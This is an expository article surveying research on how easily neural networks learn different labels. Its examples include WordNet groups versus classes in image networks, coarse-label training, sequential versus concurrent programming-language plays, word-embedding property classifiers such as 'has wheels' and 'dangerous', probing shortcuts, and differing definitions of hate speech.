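ResNet-50's accuracy rises by 18.7 percentage points when the scoring moves from classes to WordNet groups. Random groups of the same size, used as a control, raise it by 8.6 points. The other 10.1 points arise because the network tends to confuse things that resemble each other, and these usually share a WordNet group. 89% of its mistakes stay inside the right WordNet group, compared with 41% for the random groups.

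A random group is also a weaker property than a class, because every tabby cat belongs to the same random group, just as every tabby cat is an animal. In both groupings, an image's class determines its group, and the base rates are the same, so neither factor can explain the 10-point difference.

The networks also learned the meaningful groups sooner. ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on the WordNet groups after 6 passes through the training data, but needed 64 for the random ones. With 72 groups of unequal size, the figures were 31 and 114. A language model that sorted encyclopedia entries also did better with meaningful groups. Its error rate was 0.67% with 14 classes, 0.48% with five random groups and 0.37% with five meaningful ones.

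Malashin and colleagues think that the classes in a broad category share features, so the network encounters those features more often and learns them first. Their tests did not support two other explanations, that broad categories need only the network's early layers or only the coarse detail in an image. Later layers gave better results for both broad and narrow categories, and in early training broad categories depended on fine detail at least as much as narrow ones did.

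A correct answer about the class is also correct about the group, so group accuracy can never be lower than class accuracy. This method therefore can't reveal when a broad label is harder to learn than a narrow one. Finding out whether a network can learn the broad label alone requires training it on that label.

### Training on broad labels from the start

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *An extremely coarse feedback signal is sufficient for learning human-aligned visual representations*, did this with hundreds of networks. They trained each one from random weights on ImageNet images and, within each type of network, kept the training settings the same while they changed the labels. They made the coarse labels in four ways:

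- Splits by a pretrained network: they took the numbers with which a network such as CLIP describes each image, found the axes along which these numbers vary most, and cut each axis at its median. One cut gives two classes and six cuts give up to 64.
- WordNet ancestors: they replaced each class with a broader category, which gave between 2 and 57 classes.
- Annotated attributes: they marked each class as natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, which gave eight classes.
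- Raw-pixel splits: they applied the median cuts to the pixel values themselves, which mainly separates images by brightness, colour and rough layout.

Only the WordNet and attribute labels are weaker properties of the original classes, because every image of a class gets the same new label. The splits sort individual images, so two pictures of the same breed of dog may end up in different groups.

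Every network learned its task well above chance, and accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. But the number of classes alone doesn't determine how hard a label is to learn, because accuracy at the same number of classes also differed widely depending on which pretrained network supplied the labels. Unequal class sizes can explain little of this difference, since always choosing the largest of the eight groups would be right 17.5% of the time with CLIP's labels and 15.5% with AlexNet's. The published comparison of accuracies covers only labels from pretrained networks, so it doesn't show whether WordNet categories are easier to learn than attributes.

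Mehta and Bonner were mainly interested in how closely the networks' internal representations matched brain recordings and human judgments of similarity. Training on just eight classes was enough to match the 1,000-class network on recordings from higher visual areas in monkeys and people. Networks trained on eight classes from CLIP matched human judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out more closely than the 1,000-class network and every pretrained model in the comparison did. Networks trained on equally coarse labels from raw pixels showed no substantial match with the brain data, so coarseness alone can't account for the good results.

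These measures show how a network arranges objects relative to one another, but a network could arrange them much as people do and still misclassify difficult images.

### Passing easy images and failing hard ones

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, proved that this kind of failure can happen. Their example is telling cats from dogs. Most pictures show the ears, whose shape is enough to tell the two apart. A close-up of fur shows no ears, so the network has to recognize the fur of particular breeds.

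Their mathematical model has two broad categories, each with k subclasses. An image consists of many small patches. Some contain the category's common feature, some contain a feature found only in the image's subclass, and the rest are noise. Easy images have both kinds of feature. In hard images, noise replaces the common feature, and some patches contain weak traces of the other category's common feature.

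The network has two layers and trains only on easy images. The two theorems differ only in the labels and in their conditions on k:

- With broad labels, the error rate on easy test images approaches zero as the dimension of the patches grows. On hard images it stays above a fixed constant, even if training continues for any polynomial number of steps.
- With subclass labels, the error rate approaches zero on both easy and hard images.

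The proof tracks the units that detect each feature. Under broad labels, the common feature appears in every image of its category, while each subclass feature appears in only about one in k. The units for the common feature therefore grow about k times as fast. Once they classify the training images well, the error is close to zero and the network learns little else. The response to a subclass feature ends up about k times weaker, too weak to determine how a hard image is classified. Under subclass labels, both features appear equally often among the images of a subclass, so the network learns them at a similar rate.

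This is much like masking, because the common feature is already enough to predict the right label in training. A high score on a broad label after relabelling may therefore come entirely from easy images, so the test set needs images without the most obvious cue.

The result depends on strong simplifications. The features in the model are unrelated to one another, and training includes no hard images. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that these simplifications exaggerate the effect. They leave open what happens when the training set includes a few hard images, but expect that a network might overfit before learning the rare features.

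Their experiments with real images agree with the theory up to a point. They first trained networks on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things, using labels at different levels of detail, and then trained the same networks to sort the same images into 11 broad groups. A baseline network used the 11 broad labels in both stages. More detailed labels in the first stage reduced errors on the broad groups when there were fewer than about 1,000 classes. With more classes, errors rose again, and giving every image its own label produced very poor results.

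So a broad label can be easier to score well on but worse to train on. If a network fails on "animal", training it on species may fix the problem.

### Three kinds of control label

Hong and colleagues also gave images random class labels in the first stage, which did worse than every other way of making the classes. This control is harsher than the one in *Hypernym Bias*, which kept all the images of a class together, and both controls differ from the raw-pixel labels.

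| Control label | What it keeps | How a network could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Random grouping of whole classes | Number and size of groups, and the unity of each class | By recognising the classes and memorising which group each belongs to |
| Groups based on raw pixels | Number of groups and approximately equal halves at each cut | By measuring brightness, colour and layout |
| A random label for each image | Number of groups | Only by memorising the training images |

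For a relabelling run, a random group of classes is usually the right comparison. Suppose a network learns "animal" at 97%, and a fresh copy learns an equally large random group of classes at 70%. Since the number and size of the groups are the same, the 27-point difference must come from something that animals have in common, though that may still be a shortcut such as a background of grass. Giving each image a random label would be a poor control, because no rule connects those labels to the images and almost any real label would be easier to learn.

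The random scores in *Hypernym Bias* probably overestimate how well a network trained only on three random groups would do. The networks in that paper had already learned to distinguish 1,000 classes by training on a separate label for each. A network trained only on the three groups would have to discover the differences between classes with much less information from its labels.

### Attributes that are harder to learn than the class

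Weaker properties can come from visible attributes as well as broad categories. Many methods use such attributes to explain an image classifier's output, for example by tracing the answer "bedroom" to the presence of a bed. They usually assume that the network recognises beds more easily than bedrooms.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption on two pairs of datasets in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They compared 365 kinds of scene from Places365 with the objects, parts, colours and textures annotated in Broden, and 200 bird species with 112 bird attributes. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with a property above those without it. Because average precision depends on how common a property is, they calculated it as if each property were as rare as a single class, one image in 365 in the scene comparison and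 one in 200 in the bird comparison.

| | Median score for attributes | Median score for classes | Random ranking (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% | about 0.3% |
| Birds | 2.3% | 65.9% | about 0.5% |

The attributes were much harder than the classes in both cases. The explanations might have used only the easier attributes, so Ramaswamy and colleagues picked ten random scene classes and compared each class's score with the scores of the five attributes that mattered most in its explanation. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and its attributes all scored lower: 39.9% for toilets, 18.8% for showers, 12.6% for countertops, 11.1% for bathtubs and 9.6% for screen doors. "Kitchen" scored 33.9%, which was also higher than all five of its attributes. Across the ten scenes, 36 of the 50 attributes scored lower than the class they helped to explain.

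There were exceptions, such as "water park", which scored 38.3% while roller coasters scored 73.0% and hot tubs 59.1%. Still, each of the ten scenes had at least one attribute that was harder than the scene itself.

A likely reason is that a scene offers many cues. Tiles, a mirror and the shape of the room may all point to a bathroom, so a network can recognise it even when one of them is missing. But a cup or a door frame may take up only a small part of the image and look different from one image to the next.

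The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain, for three reasons. The first is that the classifiers for classes and attributes were trained differently. The class scores came from networks trained on those classes. For the attributes, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to the output of a frozen network trained on ImageNet. Some of the scene attributes had little more than ten positive examples. Using a network trained on scenes instead made no significant difference, but that network had not been trained on the attributes either.

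The choice of base rate also lowers the scores of common attributes. Each of the 112 bird attributes is typical of at least ten species, so it is far more common than any one species. A detector might accept 80% of the birds with an attribute and 10% of those without it. If half the birds have the attribute, 89% of the birds it accepts will have it. If only one bird in 200 has the attribute, that share falls to 3.9%. In another part of the paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues measured 32 fairly common scene attributes by AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, and found averages of 92% on one set of images and 88% on another. A low average precision at an artificially low base rate therefore doesn't mean that the attribute is nearly unlearnable.

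Finally, the labels may be hard to reproduce. The 125 participants in one study identified 72% of the labelled attributes in an image when they had to check eight, and 57% when they had to check 32. Fatigue or carelessness surely explains some of the misses, but if people often can't find an attribute that the annotators marked, a network may fail on it for the same reason.

Most scene attributes aren't strictly weaker properties, since a photograph of a bathroom may not show the toilet, but the finding still matters for relabelling. If the network recognises bathrooms better than toilets, a failed run on "toilet" can't show that toilets make bathrooms difficult to recognise. Running the original label as well would reveal whether the network does better on bathrooms, and would be a fairer comparison than the published one.

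### A strict and a loose programming language

Programming languages provide a case where one rule is exactly a weaker version of another. The data in *On the Learnability of Programming Language Semantics* (Ghica and Alyahya, 2017) are records of how a piece of a program interacts with the rest of it. Each record, called a play, is a sequence of moves. A move is either a question, which starts a computation, or an answer, which returns its result. Each move belongs to either the piece of program or its surroundings, and every move except the first has a pointer to the earlier move it responds to.

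The researchers used two versions of a small language called Idealised Algol. The sequential version does one thing at a time, and its plays obey three rules:

- Alternation: the two sides take turns.
- Bracketing: an answer must respond to the most recent question that is still unanswered.
- Visibility: a move may respond only to a move that is still in view. Later exchanges can temporarily hide earlier moves.

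The concurrent version can do several things at once, and has two looser rules:

- Fork: a move may respond only to a question that is still unanswered.
- Join: a question can't receive its answer until all the questions asked in response to it have received theirs.

For example, a sequential program that runs two commands starts the first, waits for it to finish, then starts the second. A concurrent program can start the second while the first is still running. The program then makes two moves in a row, which breaks alternation. Every sequential play is also legal in the concurrent language, so concurrent legality is a weaker property than sequential legality.

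### The perplexity test

Ghica and Alyahya trained LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one step at a time, to predict the next move rather than to classify plays. They trained each network only on legal plays from one language. The training sets had either 10,000 or 100,000 randomly generated plays of up to 50 moves, and the validation and test sets had 10,000 each. They repeated this for functions of different complexity, with one or five arguments.

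They measured success by perplexity. If a network gives probability Q(xᵢ) to the item xᵢ that actually occurs, its perplexity over N items is

Ψ = 2^(−(1/N) Σ log₂Q(xᵢ)).

A network has a perplexity of 1 if it always assigns probability 1 to the correct move, and a perplexity of 8 if it always spreads its probability evenly over eight possible moves.

A network that has learned the language should have about the same perplexity on its training plays as on new legal plays, and higher perplexity on illegal plays. To produce illegal plays, Ghica and Alyahya inserted, deleted or replaced moves at random, with up to five edits in a play of 50 moves. With 100,000 training plays, perplexity was about two to seven times as high on the edited plays as on legal ones.

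The sequential networks had similar perplexities on training and validation plays, and much higher perplexities on edited plays. The concurrent networks' perplexities differed by a factor of up to almost two. Ghica and Alyahya describe this as a difference between testing and validation, but they probably mean training and validation, since a good network should show a gap between testing and validation. They concluded that the sequential language, which has stricter rules, was more learnable.

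In a second test, they gave each network plays from the other language. The sequential networks' perplexity on concurrent plays was between 100 and 100,000 times as high as on their own plays. The concurrent networks' perplexity on sequential plays was only somewhat higher than on their own validation plays.

### Whether perplexity can rank the two languages

Perplexity combines two quantities, as this standard identity shows:

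log₂Ψ = H + D.

H is the unpredictability of the plays, and D is the penalty for the network's wrong probabilities. Only D measures what the network has failed to learn. A looser language allows more continuations at each step, so its H tends to be higher, even if the network knows the rules perfectly.

The simplest function in the experiments, which can call a single argument any number of times, shows how large the difference can be. In plays without pointers that cover one run of this function, the sequential language requires each call to return before the next begins. The only unfinished play of 11 moves is therefore "start" followed by five calls and five returns in alternation. The concurrent language allows several calls to be open at once in such plays, provided that returns never outnumber calls at any point (the prefix condition for brackets), which gives 252 plays of 11 moves.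 If all 252 were equally likely, a perfect network would have a perplexity of about 1.65 on the concurrent plays and 1 on the sequential play.

*Latent semantic analysis of game models using LSTMs* (Ghica and Alyahya, 2019) avoids the most obvious form of this mistake. It states that absolute perplexity is irrelevant and that only the differences between training, validation and test plays matter. These differences remove much of the effect of H, but they have other problems.

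A sample of the same size covers far more of the stricter, sequential language than of the concurrent one. For the simplest function, there are only 75 different sequential plays of up to 50 moves, by the same count. A training set of 10,000 must repeat them many times, and the validation set must contain largely the same plays, so a network that had memorised them would have consistent perplexities. The concurrent language has more than 60 trillion plays of exactly 50 moves. The discrepancy of almost two occurred for this function, and the researchers suggest that larger samples might help.

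The edited plays also favour the sequential language. If the two sides take turns, deleting or inserting a move in the middle puts two moves by the same side next to each other. A network could detect this from the previous move alone, so it could have a high perplexity on the edited plays without having learned anything about bracketing or visibility. The concurrent language doesn't require the sides to alternate, and some edits don't break any of its rules. For example, adding another call to an unfinished play of the simplest function produces a legal play. The test then penalises the network for having a low perplexity on a legal sequence.

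Alternation could also explain the very high perplexities in the second test. Concurrent plays often contain two consecutive moves by the same side. A network trained only on sequential plays has had no examples of this, so it may give the second move a probability close to zero, and a few such moves are enough to greatly raise the perplexity. The test shows that the network can distinguish the languages, but not which of the three rules it has learned.

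### What removing the pointers did to the rules

In the 2017 experiments, Ghica and Alyahya removed the pointers, since writing them as numbers would have made the vocabulary too large. This affected the visibility rule most, because the rule restricts which earlier move a new move may respond to, and a play without pointers doesn't record that choice.

Their own example of a violation has the moves q₁, q₂, q₃, q₂, q₃. The last move is illegal if it responds to the first q₂, which is out of view by then, but legal if it responds to the second. Without pointers, the strict language lost much of what made it strict, because the two plays are identical and no network could learn to accept one and reject the other.

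The lack of pointers affected the other rules less. Alternation needs no pointers, and bracketing can still rule out answers that don't match the latest open question. Fork and join refer to pointers, but for the simplest function the order of the moves is enough to check them. With more complex functions, it may be unclear which of several identical questions a move responds to.

In 2019 the researchers repeated the test between languages with pointers, writing each one as the number of steps back to the earlier move. The sequential networks' perplexity was more than 10,000 times as high on concurrent plays as on sequential plays. Without pointers the difference was smaller, but still large enough to distinguish the languages. They left pointers out of the test with edited plays, so neither paper isolates the effect of the visibility rule.

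With pointers, the concurrent networks' perplexity was up to 100 times as high on sequential plays as on concurrent ones, although every sequential play is legal in the concurrent language. Ghica and Alyahya explain that sequential plays are very rare among concurrent ones, so the training data contained hardly any. Perplexity therefore measures how typical a play is, and a legal play can be very untypical. They suggest that this could help recognise a programming style. But it makes perplexity a poor test of whether a network has learned which plays are legal.

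Perplexity also depended on how the pointers were written. When the researchers used arbitrary names instead of steps back, perplexity for the simplest sequential function rose from a reported value below 1, which their formula can't produce, to 22.5. Part of that increase has nothing to do with learning, because nobody can predict a randomly chosen name. A separate experiment they cite avoids this problem by using a classifier, which had to recognise the pattern "abab", in which two names alternate. Its precision fell below 60% once there were too many names to memorise, although a person can learn the pattern from a handful of examples. The difficulty of a label therefore depends partly on how the inputs are encoded, and a different encoding could change which of two labels is easier.

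The 2019 paper also qualifies the original conclusion. It repeats that the sequential language tended to be easier to recognise, but leaves open whether more structured languages are easier to learn in general.

A relabelling run could compare the two languages more directly by training classifiers on the same sequences, with pointers, labelled first by sequential and then by concurrent legality. The set would need single-failure examples for alternation, bracketing and visibility. Any of these that satisfy fork and join would change from illegal to legal under the looser concurrent label.

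## Properties of words: having wheels and being dangerous

A program can generate as many legal and illegal sequences of a programming language as an experiment needs. But a researcher testing whether a classifier has learned which things have wheels is limited to existing words, and most words for wheeled things also name vehicles.

The classifiers in this case take word embeddings as input. An embedding represents a word as a long list of numbers, which a program derives from the word's contexts in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists, so "car" is near "lorry" and far from "banana".

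Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, labelled words by one property at a time, such as having wheels or being dangerous, and trained separate classifiers for each property. This is close to a series of relabelling runs. The main difference is that they trained only small classifiers on top of fixed embeddings, so the experiment tests whether the embeddings contain a property in usable form. They also had no failed classifier to diagnose.

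### Turning property norms into labels

The labels came from property norms, which are lists of the properties people mention when describing something. Thirty participants described each of 638 concepts by completing cues such as "has", "is", "does" and "made of". The published norms include every property that at least two participants gave.

People tend to leave out obvious properties. The norms describe a falcon as a bird but not as an animal. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) reports that participants gave "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals in the same norms. A property's absence from the norms is therefore a poor reason to label a word as a negative example of it.

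Sommerauer and Fokkens corrected the labels by first applying logic and then checking the results by hand. Every bird is an animal, so they labelled all the birds as positives for "is an animal". Food almost never has wheels, so they labelled the foods as negatives for "has wheels".

This produced clean labels but one-sided negatives. The negatives for "has wheels" were mostly foods, animals and plants, and a classifier could reject all of them without any information about wheels. The researchers therefore also looked for words whose embeddings were close to those of the positives. For "has wheels", they started from "car", "sledge" and "ship". They asked crowd workers whether each word had the property, and the workers could answer "yes", "mostly", "possibly" or "no". The researchers counted "yes" and "mostly" as positive and "no" as negative, and left out the doubtful cases.

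### Which properties the classifiers recovered

They trained a logistic regression, which weighs each number in the embedding separately, and a small neural network, which can also use combinations. For comparison, they used a method based only on overall similarity, which averaged the embeddings of the positive examples and accepted the words closest to that average. If a classifier did much better than this method, they took it as a sign that the embedding contained the property itself.

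The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted words that have the property) and recall (the share of words with the property that the method accepts). The maximum is 1. Because F1 depends on how common the property is, the table also includes the score of a classifier that always answers "yes", calculated from the published class sizes.

| Property | Positives / negatives | Always "yes" (calculated) | Overall similarity | Trained classifiers |
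|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in cooking | 142 / 61 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Found in seas | 83 / 72 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Dangerous | 177 / 104 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Kills | 101 / 69 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84–0.85 |
| Black | 42 / 89 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47–0.64 |
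| Red | 29 / 80 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51–0.54 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens predicted that embeddings would capture properties that affect how things interact with the world, such as being dangerous, but not colours or materials. The scores for cooking, danger, red and yellow fit this prediction, but those for wood and black do not. The researchers suspect that these two are false successes. Many of the negatives for "made of wood" were animals and foods, and many of the positives for "black" were animals, so a classifier could do well on either property by recognising broad categories.

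The comparison with overall similarity did not catch this. Wood has the largest gap between the two methods in the table, 0.71, so by the original reasoning it should be the clearest case of a property that the embeddings contain. But the similarity method doesn't use the negative examples. It fails because wooden things are too varied to lie close to one average, while a trained classifier can learn to reject animals and food. A gap between the methods therefore shows that the positives don't form a single cluster, but not that the classifier has found what they have in common.

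The base rates also make the difference between danger and colour look larger than it is. The score for "dangerous" is 0.34 higher than the best score for "red", but each is only 0.11 or 0.12 above the score from always answering "yes" for that property.

### Wheels or vehicles

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise only vehicles. The next table uses invented numbers to show how its score on "has wheels" would change with the test words.

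| Invented test set of 100 words | Positives accepted | Negatives rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 wheeled vehicles; 50 foods and animals | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100% |
| 50 wheeled vehicles; 25 foods and animals, 25 vehicles without wheels | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 75% |
| 50 wheeled vehicles; 50 vehicles without wheels | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% |
| 25 wheeled vehicles, 25 other things with wheels; 50 vehicles without wheels | 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 25% |

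The classifier is the same in every row. It mislabels sledges and canoes as having wheels, and suitcases and office chairs as lacking them. On a test set with 25 words of each of the four kinds, it would score 50%, the same as guessing.

A property therefore counts as learned only if the data separate it from the categories it usually occurs with. This requires hard negatives, which belong to the category but lack the property, and hard positives, which have the property but don't belong to the category. Hard negatives serve the same purpose as single-failure examples for legal rules, but no formula can generate them.

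By this standard, the evidence on wheels is half complete. A score of 0.96 with 79 positives allows about seven mistakes among 428 words. A pure vehicle detector could score that well only if the data contained at most about seven vehicles without wheels, but Sommerauer and Fokkens say there was a large group of them. The classifiers correctly rejected "sled" and "skidoo", which the similarity method accepted. However, the wheeled things the paper discusses, such as a unicycle, a limousine and an ambulance, are all vehicles, so the classifiers may have learned something like "road or rail vehicle".

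The evidence for "dangerous" is better than its score suggests. Most of the positives were weapons, yet the classifiers also accepted "cocaine" and "hepatitis C", whose embeddings are nothing like those of weapons. They also accepted "rhinoceros" but rejected "giraffe" and "zebra". On a smaller set with only crowd-labelled words, which had a better mix of negatives, the score fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. However, the example words are few and hand-picked, the data set is small, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

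Their test with ambiguous words shows how badly a classifier can do when two categories that were separate in training overlap in the test set. They trained classifiers for "is an animal" and "is food" on words that were clearly one or the other, then tested them on a set that included words that are both, such as "chicken" and "rabbit". The "animal" classifier scored 0.88, but the "food" classifier scored only 0.36, far below the 0.79 it would have scored by always answering "yes". The classifiers recognised only the dominant sense of each word. In the training data, words for food were mostly not words for animals, so the classifiers had not learned that a word could be both.

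### How a classifier chooses between two features

When two features predict the label equally well, the labels give no reason to prefer either, so what the classifier learns depends on how strongly each feature shows up in its inputs.

Let **a** be the average change in an embedding when a thing is a vehicle rather than something else, and **b** the average change when it has wheels rather than none. Assume that the two changes simply add up. Measured from the midpoint of the data, wheeled vehicles then lie at (**a** + **b**)/2, and foods and animals at −(**a** + **b**)/2. A classifier trained on these two groups can separate them by scoring each word along the direction **a** + **b** and accepting it if the score is positive. A sledge, which is a vehicle without wheels, lies at (**a** − **b**)/2, so its score is

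½(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**) = ½(|**a**|² − |**b**|²).

A suitcase gets the same score as the sledge, with the opposite sign. If being a vehicle changes the embedding by 3 units and having wheels changes it by 1, the sledge scores 4 and the suitcase −4. The classifier therefore accepts the sledge and rejects the suitcase, even though "has wheels" fitted its training data perfectly. The squared length of each change acts as the feature's strength, and the classifier follows the stronger feature.

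Language models show a similar pattern when they are fine-tuned, or trained further on new examples. A model fine-tuned to separate Spanish code from English prose tends to sort new texts by language, so it groups English code with the prose. Models usually rely on features that mark a whole text, such as its language or use of capital letters, over subtler ones, such as whether the text contains a lie. Researchers can give each feature a single strength score, like a chess rating, and use the scores to predict fairly well which of two features a model will follow. The scores depend on the training method, so the stronger of two features in a fine-tuned model may be the weaker one in a simple classifier that takes the same model's internal values as input.

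A classifier can still learn a weaker feature if the training data include enough counterexamples, and their number matters more than their share of the data. Naming the intended feature in the instructions also helps in fine-tuning, but does little for a simple classifier on top of a fixed model. For wheels, the counterexamples would be words for sledges and suitcases, added to the training set as well as the test set. If a classifier still fails on new words of those kinds, having wheels may be hard to read from the embeddings.

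### Language models and hard negatives

The 2018 embeddings gave each word one fixed list of numbers. Later models such as BERT compute a new list for each sentence the word appears in, so "chicken" can have different representations in a sentence about a farmyard and in a recipe.

Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021), in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, tested BERT on the typical properties of nouns. They first gave it sentences such as "most balloons are ___" and checked whether its ten most likely completions included an adjective that a set of norms listed for the noun. With the best wording, they did for 287 of 509 nouns (56.4%). Some other completions were correct but missing from the norms, so this figure probably underestimates what BERT had learned. Reporting bias is another obstacle, since people seldom write what everyone knows, such as that bananas are yellow.

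They then trained classifiers to decide whether an adjective describes a typical property of a noun, as in "red strawberry", or not, as in "rotten strawberry". "Small" is a listed property of 120 of the 509 nouns, so a classifier could score well by memorising which adjectives tend to be typical. To prevent this, they tested only on adjectives that had not appeared in training. Accuracy was 65.8% with BERT's representations left unchanged and 69.7% after fine-tuning, where guessing would give about 50%.

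Even these modest scores may partly reflect a shortcut. The researchers took example sentences from a web corpus, but they found none for 588 of the 1,566 pairs and wrote a stock sentence for each instead, such as "raspberries are edible". They had chosen some of the negative pairs because those pairs were frequent in the same corpus. Stock sentences were therefore probably more common among the positive pairs, and a classifier could have used the form of the sentence as a clue.

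Misra and colleagues varied the difficulty of the negatives directly. They gave 22 language models pairs of sentences that attribute the same property to two different things, and checked which sentence each model assigned a higher probability to. For "has striped patterns", the correct answer was a zebra. The alternative was either a random concept, such as a bat, or something similar to a zebra, such as a horse, a deer or a giraffe.

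The models did well with random alternatives, but similar ones lowered accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. With similar alternatives, the best model scored 76%, not much more than the 71% that the worst model scored with random ones. The best model was right against all four alternatives only 53% of the time, where guessing would give 6.25%. These models are old and much weaker than current ones, so the size of the drop is more instructive than the scores.

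Their norms also include properties that apply to exactly the same concepts, such as being an animal, breathing and growing. Whichever examples are chosen, a classifier's score can't show which of these three it has learned. With the sentence test, researchers can at least ask about each property by name.

### High scores without the property

Two papers from 2025 tested how much of a good score can come from something other than the property being predicted. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) predicted the properties of nouns from BERT embeddings. On one set of norms, the ten properties ranked highest for each noun gave an F1 score of 0.25. When they replaced each noun's broader categories with random ones, so that a raven might become a fruit, a musical instrument and a building, the score fell only to 0.23.

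The drop was small partly because a noun has about 13 properties on average and most of them stayed the same. Two other controls are more informative. When they gave each noun as many properties as before but chose them all at random, the score was still 0.10, compared with 0.01 for a table of random numbers. Predicting the original norms from the norms themselves scored only 0.27, so 0.25 was already close to the most the method could achieve. This maximum is low partly because 67% of the properties in this set belong to a single noun, so a model can't learn them from other nouns. Sommerauer and Fokkens avoided this problem by using only properties with at least 20 concepts.

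A second set of norms consists of ratings, such as how bright or tasty something is. The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones. When the researchers replaced the ratings with the difference in length between the noun and the property name, the correlation was 0.71. The 0.74 is therefore less impressive than it seems, because a nonsense label with the right structure did nearly as well.

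Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found the same problem in images. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a trained network's internal values, to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses. They then collected images without a horse that the horse probe misclassified as containing one, and used them as the positive examples for a second probe, so none of its training images contained a horse. Across all 148 kinds, the second probes still averaged 74% on the real task, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

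They also replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, which lowered the accuracy of ordinary probes from 82.9% to 55.1%. Some of this drop may be due to the edited images looking odd, since even the best of their alternative methods reached only 60.7%. But the accuracy of a method trained on object outlines dropped much less, from 63.3% to 59.0%, so background must account for a good part of the difference. The outline method was more robust, but ordinary accuracy alone would have ranked it last.

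*On the Performance of Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) found that 250 examples were enough for probes to reach 97.3% of the best accuracy on average, at least for concepts relevant to the network's own task. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 9.3% in relative terms. For someone preparing labels, this suggests working on hard examples before collecting thousands of easy ones.

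Later work partly supports the division that Sommerauer and Fokkens predicted between perceptual and other properties. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared language models with people on about 4,442 words. The models matched people well on features that don't depend on the senses or bodily movement, but not on features that do. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) likewise reports that models' ratings agree closely with people's on how concrete, familiar or emotionally positive a word is. The weakness may be partly due to training, since *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes evidence that fine-tuning on some of the human ratings can substantially improve the models' ratings.

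### When a correlated feature is part of the meaning

These experiments may distinguish too sharply between a property and the features that usually accompany it. Wheels matter mostly because they move vehicles, and an embedding can represent them only through contexts such as streets and rolling. Perhaps a classifier that relies on these contexts has learned what "has wheels" means in practice.

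Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a feature spurious if it predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it. Pasture is spurious for "horse" because a horse on a beach is still a horse, and being a vehicle is spurious for "has wheels" because suitcases have wheels too. But having a backbone is necessary for being a mammal. A classifier that uses it has learned something about mammals, though not enough to exclude sharks, which also have backbones.

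This definition is too strict for concepts that can apply for several different reasons. Poison is not necessary for being dangerous, since a tiger has none, but it is not a spurious clue that a drink is dangerous. A better test is to imagine changing only the feature. If the correct label can change, the feature is part of the meaning, and the objection holds. Poison passes this test because removing it from the drink makes the drink safe. A pasture does not, because a horse is still a horse when it leaves the pasture.

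The objection is also partly right when prediction is the only goal. If nearly all the wheeled things a system will encounter are vehicles, a vehicle detector may work well enough. In diagnosis, though, if the original classifier fails on office chairs, a run that appears to show it can learn "has wheels" would draw attention away from the actual fault.

Herasimchyk and colleagues consider a version of the objection that applies to embeddings. Concepts in a set of norms are similar because they share properties, so embeddings that reproduce the same similarities might seem to contain the properties too. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that two concepts can be equally close for different reasons. The embeddings of "raven" and "crow" may lie close together because both are black, because both fly or because both are birds, and we can't tell which from the distance alone.

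## Concepts without an agreed definition: hate speech and subjective image categories

People disagree about what counts as hate speech, and no list of component conditions satisfies them all. A relabelling run on hate speech could therefore go wrong because a supposed condition was never part of the annotators' concept. Having wheels does not raise this problem because everyone agrees on what it means, and the difficulty there was finding the right examples.

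Studies of this problem use methods related to relabelling, but rarely relabelling itself. Some collect labels for separate components, and others change the definition that a model works from.

### How definitions of hate speech differ

*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) proposes five questions that a definition of hate speech should settle, and checks which of them the definitions behind 20 English datasets address. The counts below come from the paper's overview.

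| Question | Example of a difference | Datasets that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups can be targets? | Belgian law includes groups defined by language, but Dutch law does not | 18 |
| Do dominant groups count? | Some definitions cover only groups with less power in society | 5 (4 exclude dominant groups, 1 includes one) |
| Does the speaker matter? | Members of a group may reclaim a slur against it | 0 |
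| How must the text refer to the group? | By a stereotype, a slur or a group characteristic | 6 |
| What consequences could it have? | Some definitions include insults, while others require incitement | 13 |

Of the 13 datasets that address consequences, seven mention violence, six mention hatred and five mention insult. An unkind generalisation about women could therefore be a positive example in one dataset and a negative one in another.

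Definitions also differ on intent. Khurana and colleagues ask what effects the words could have, but none of their five questions is devoted to intent. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), which draws on interviews with researchers, lists intentions and impact as two of eight facets of hate speech. A thoughtless remark that spreads contempt for a group might count as hate speech if judged by its impact but not if judged by its intention.

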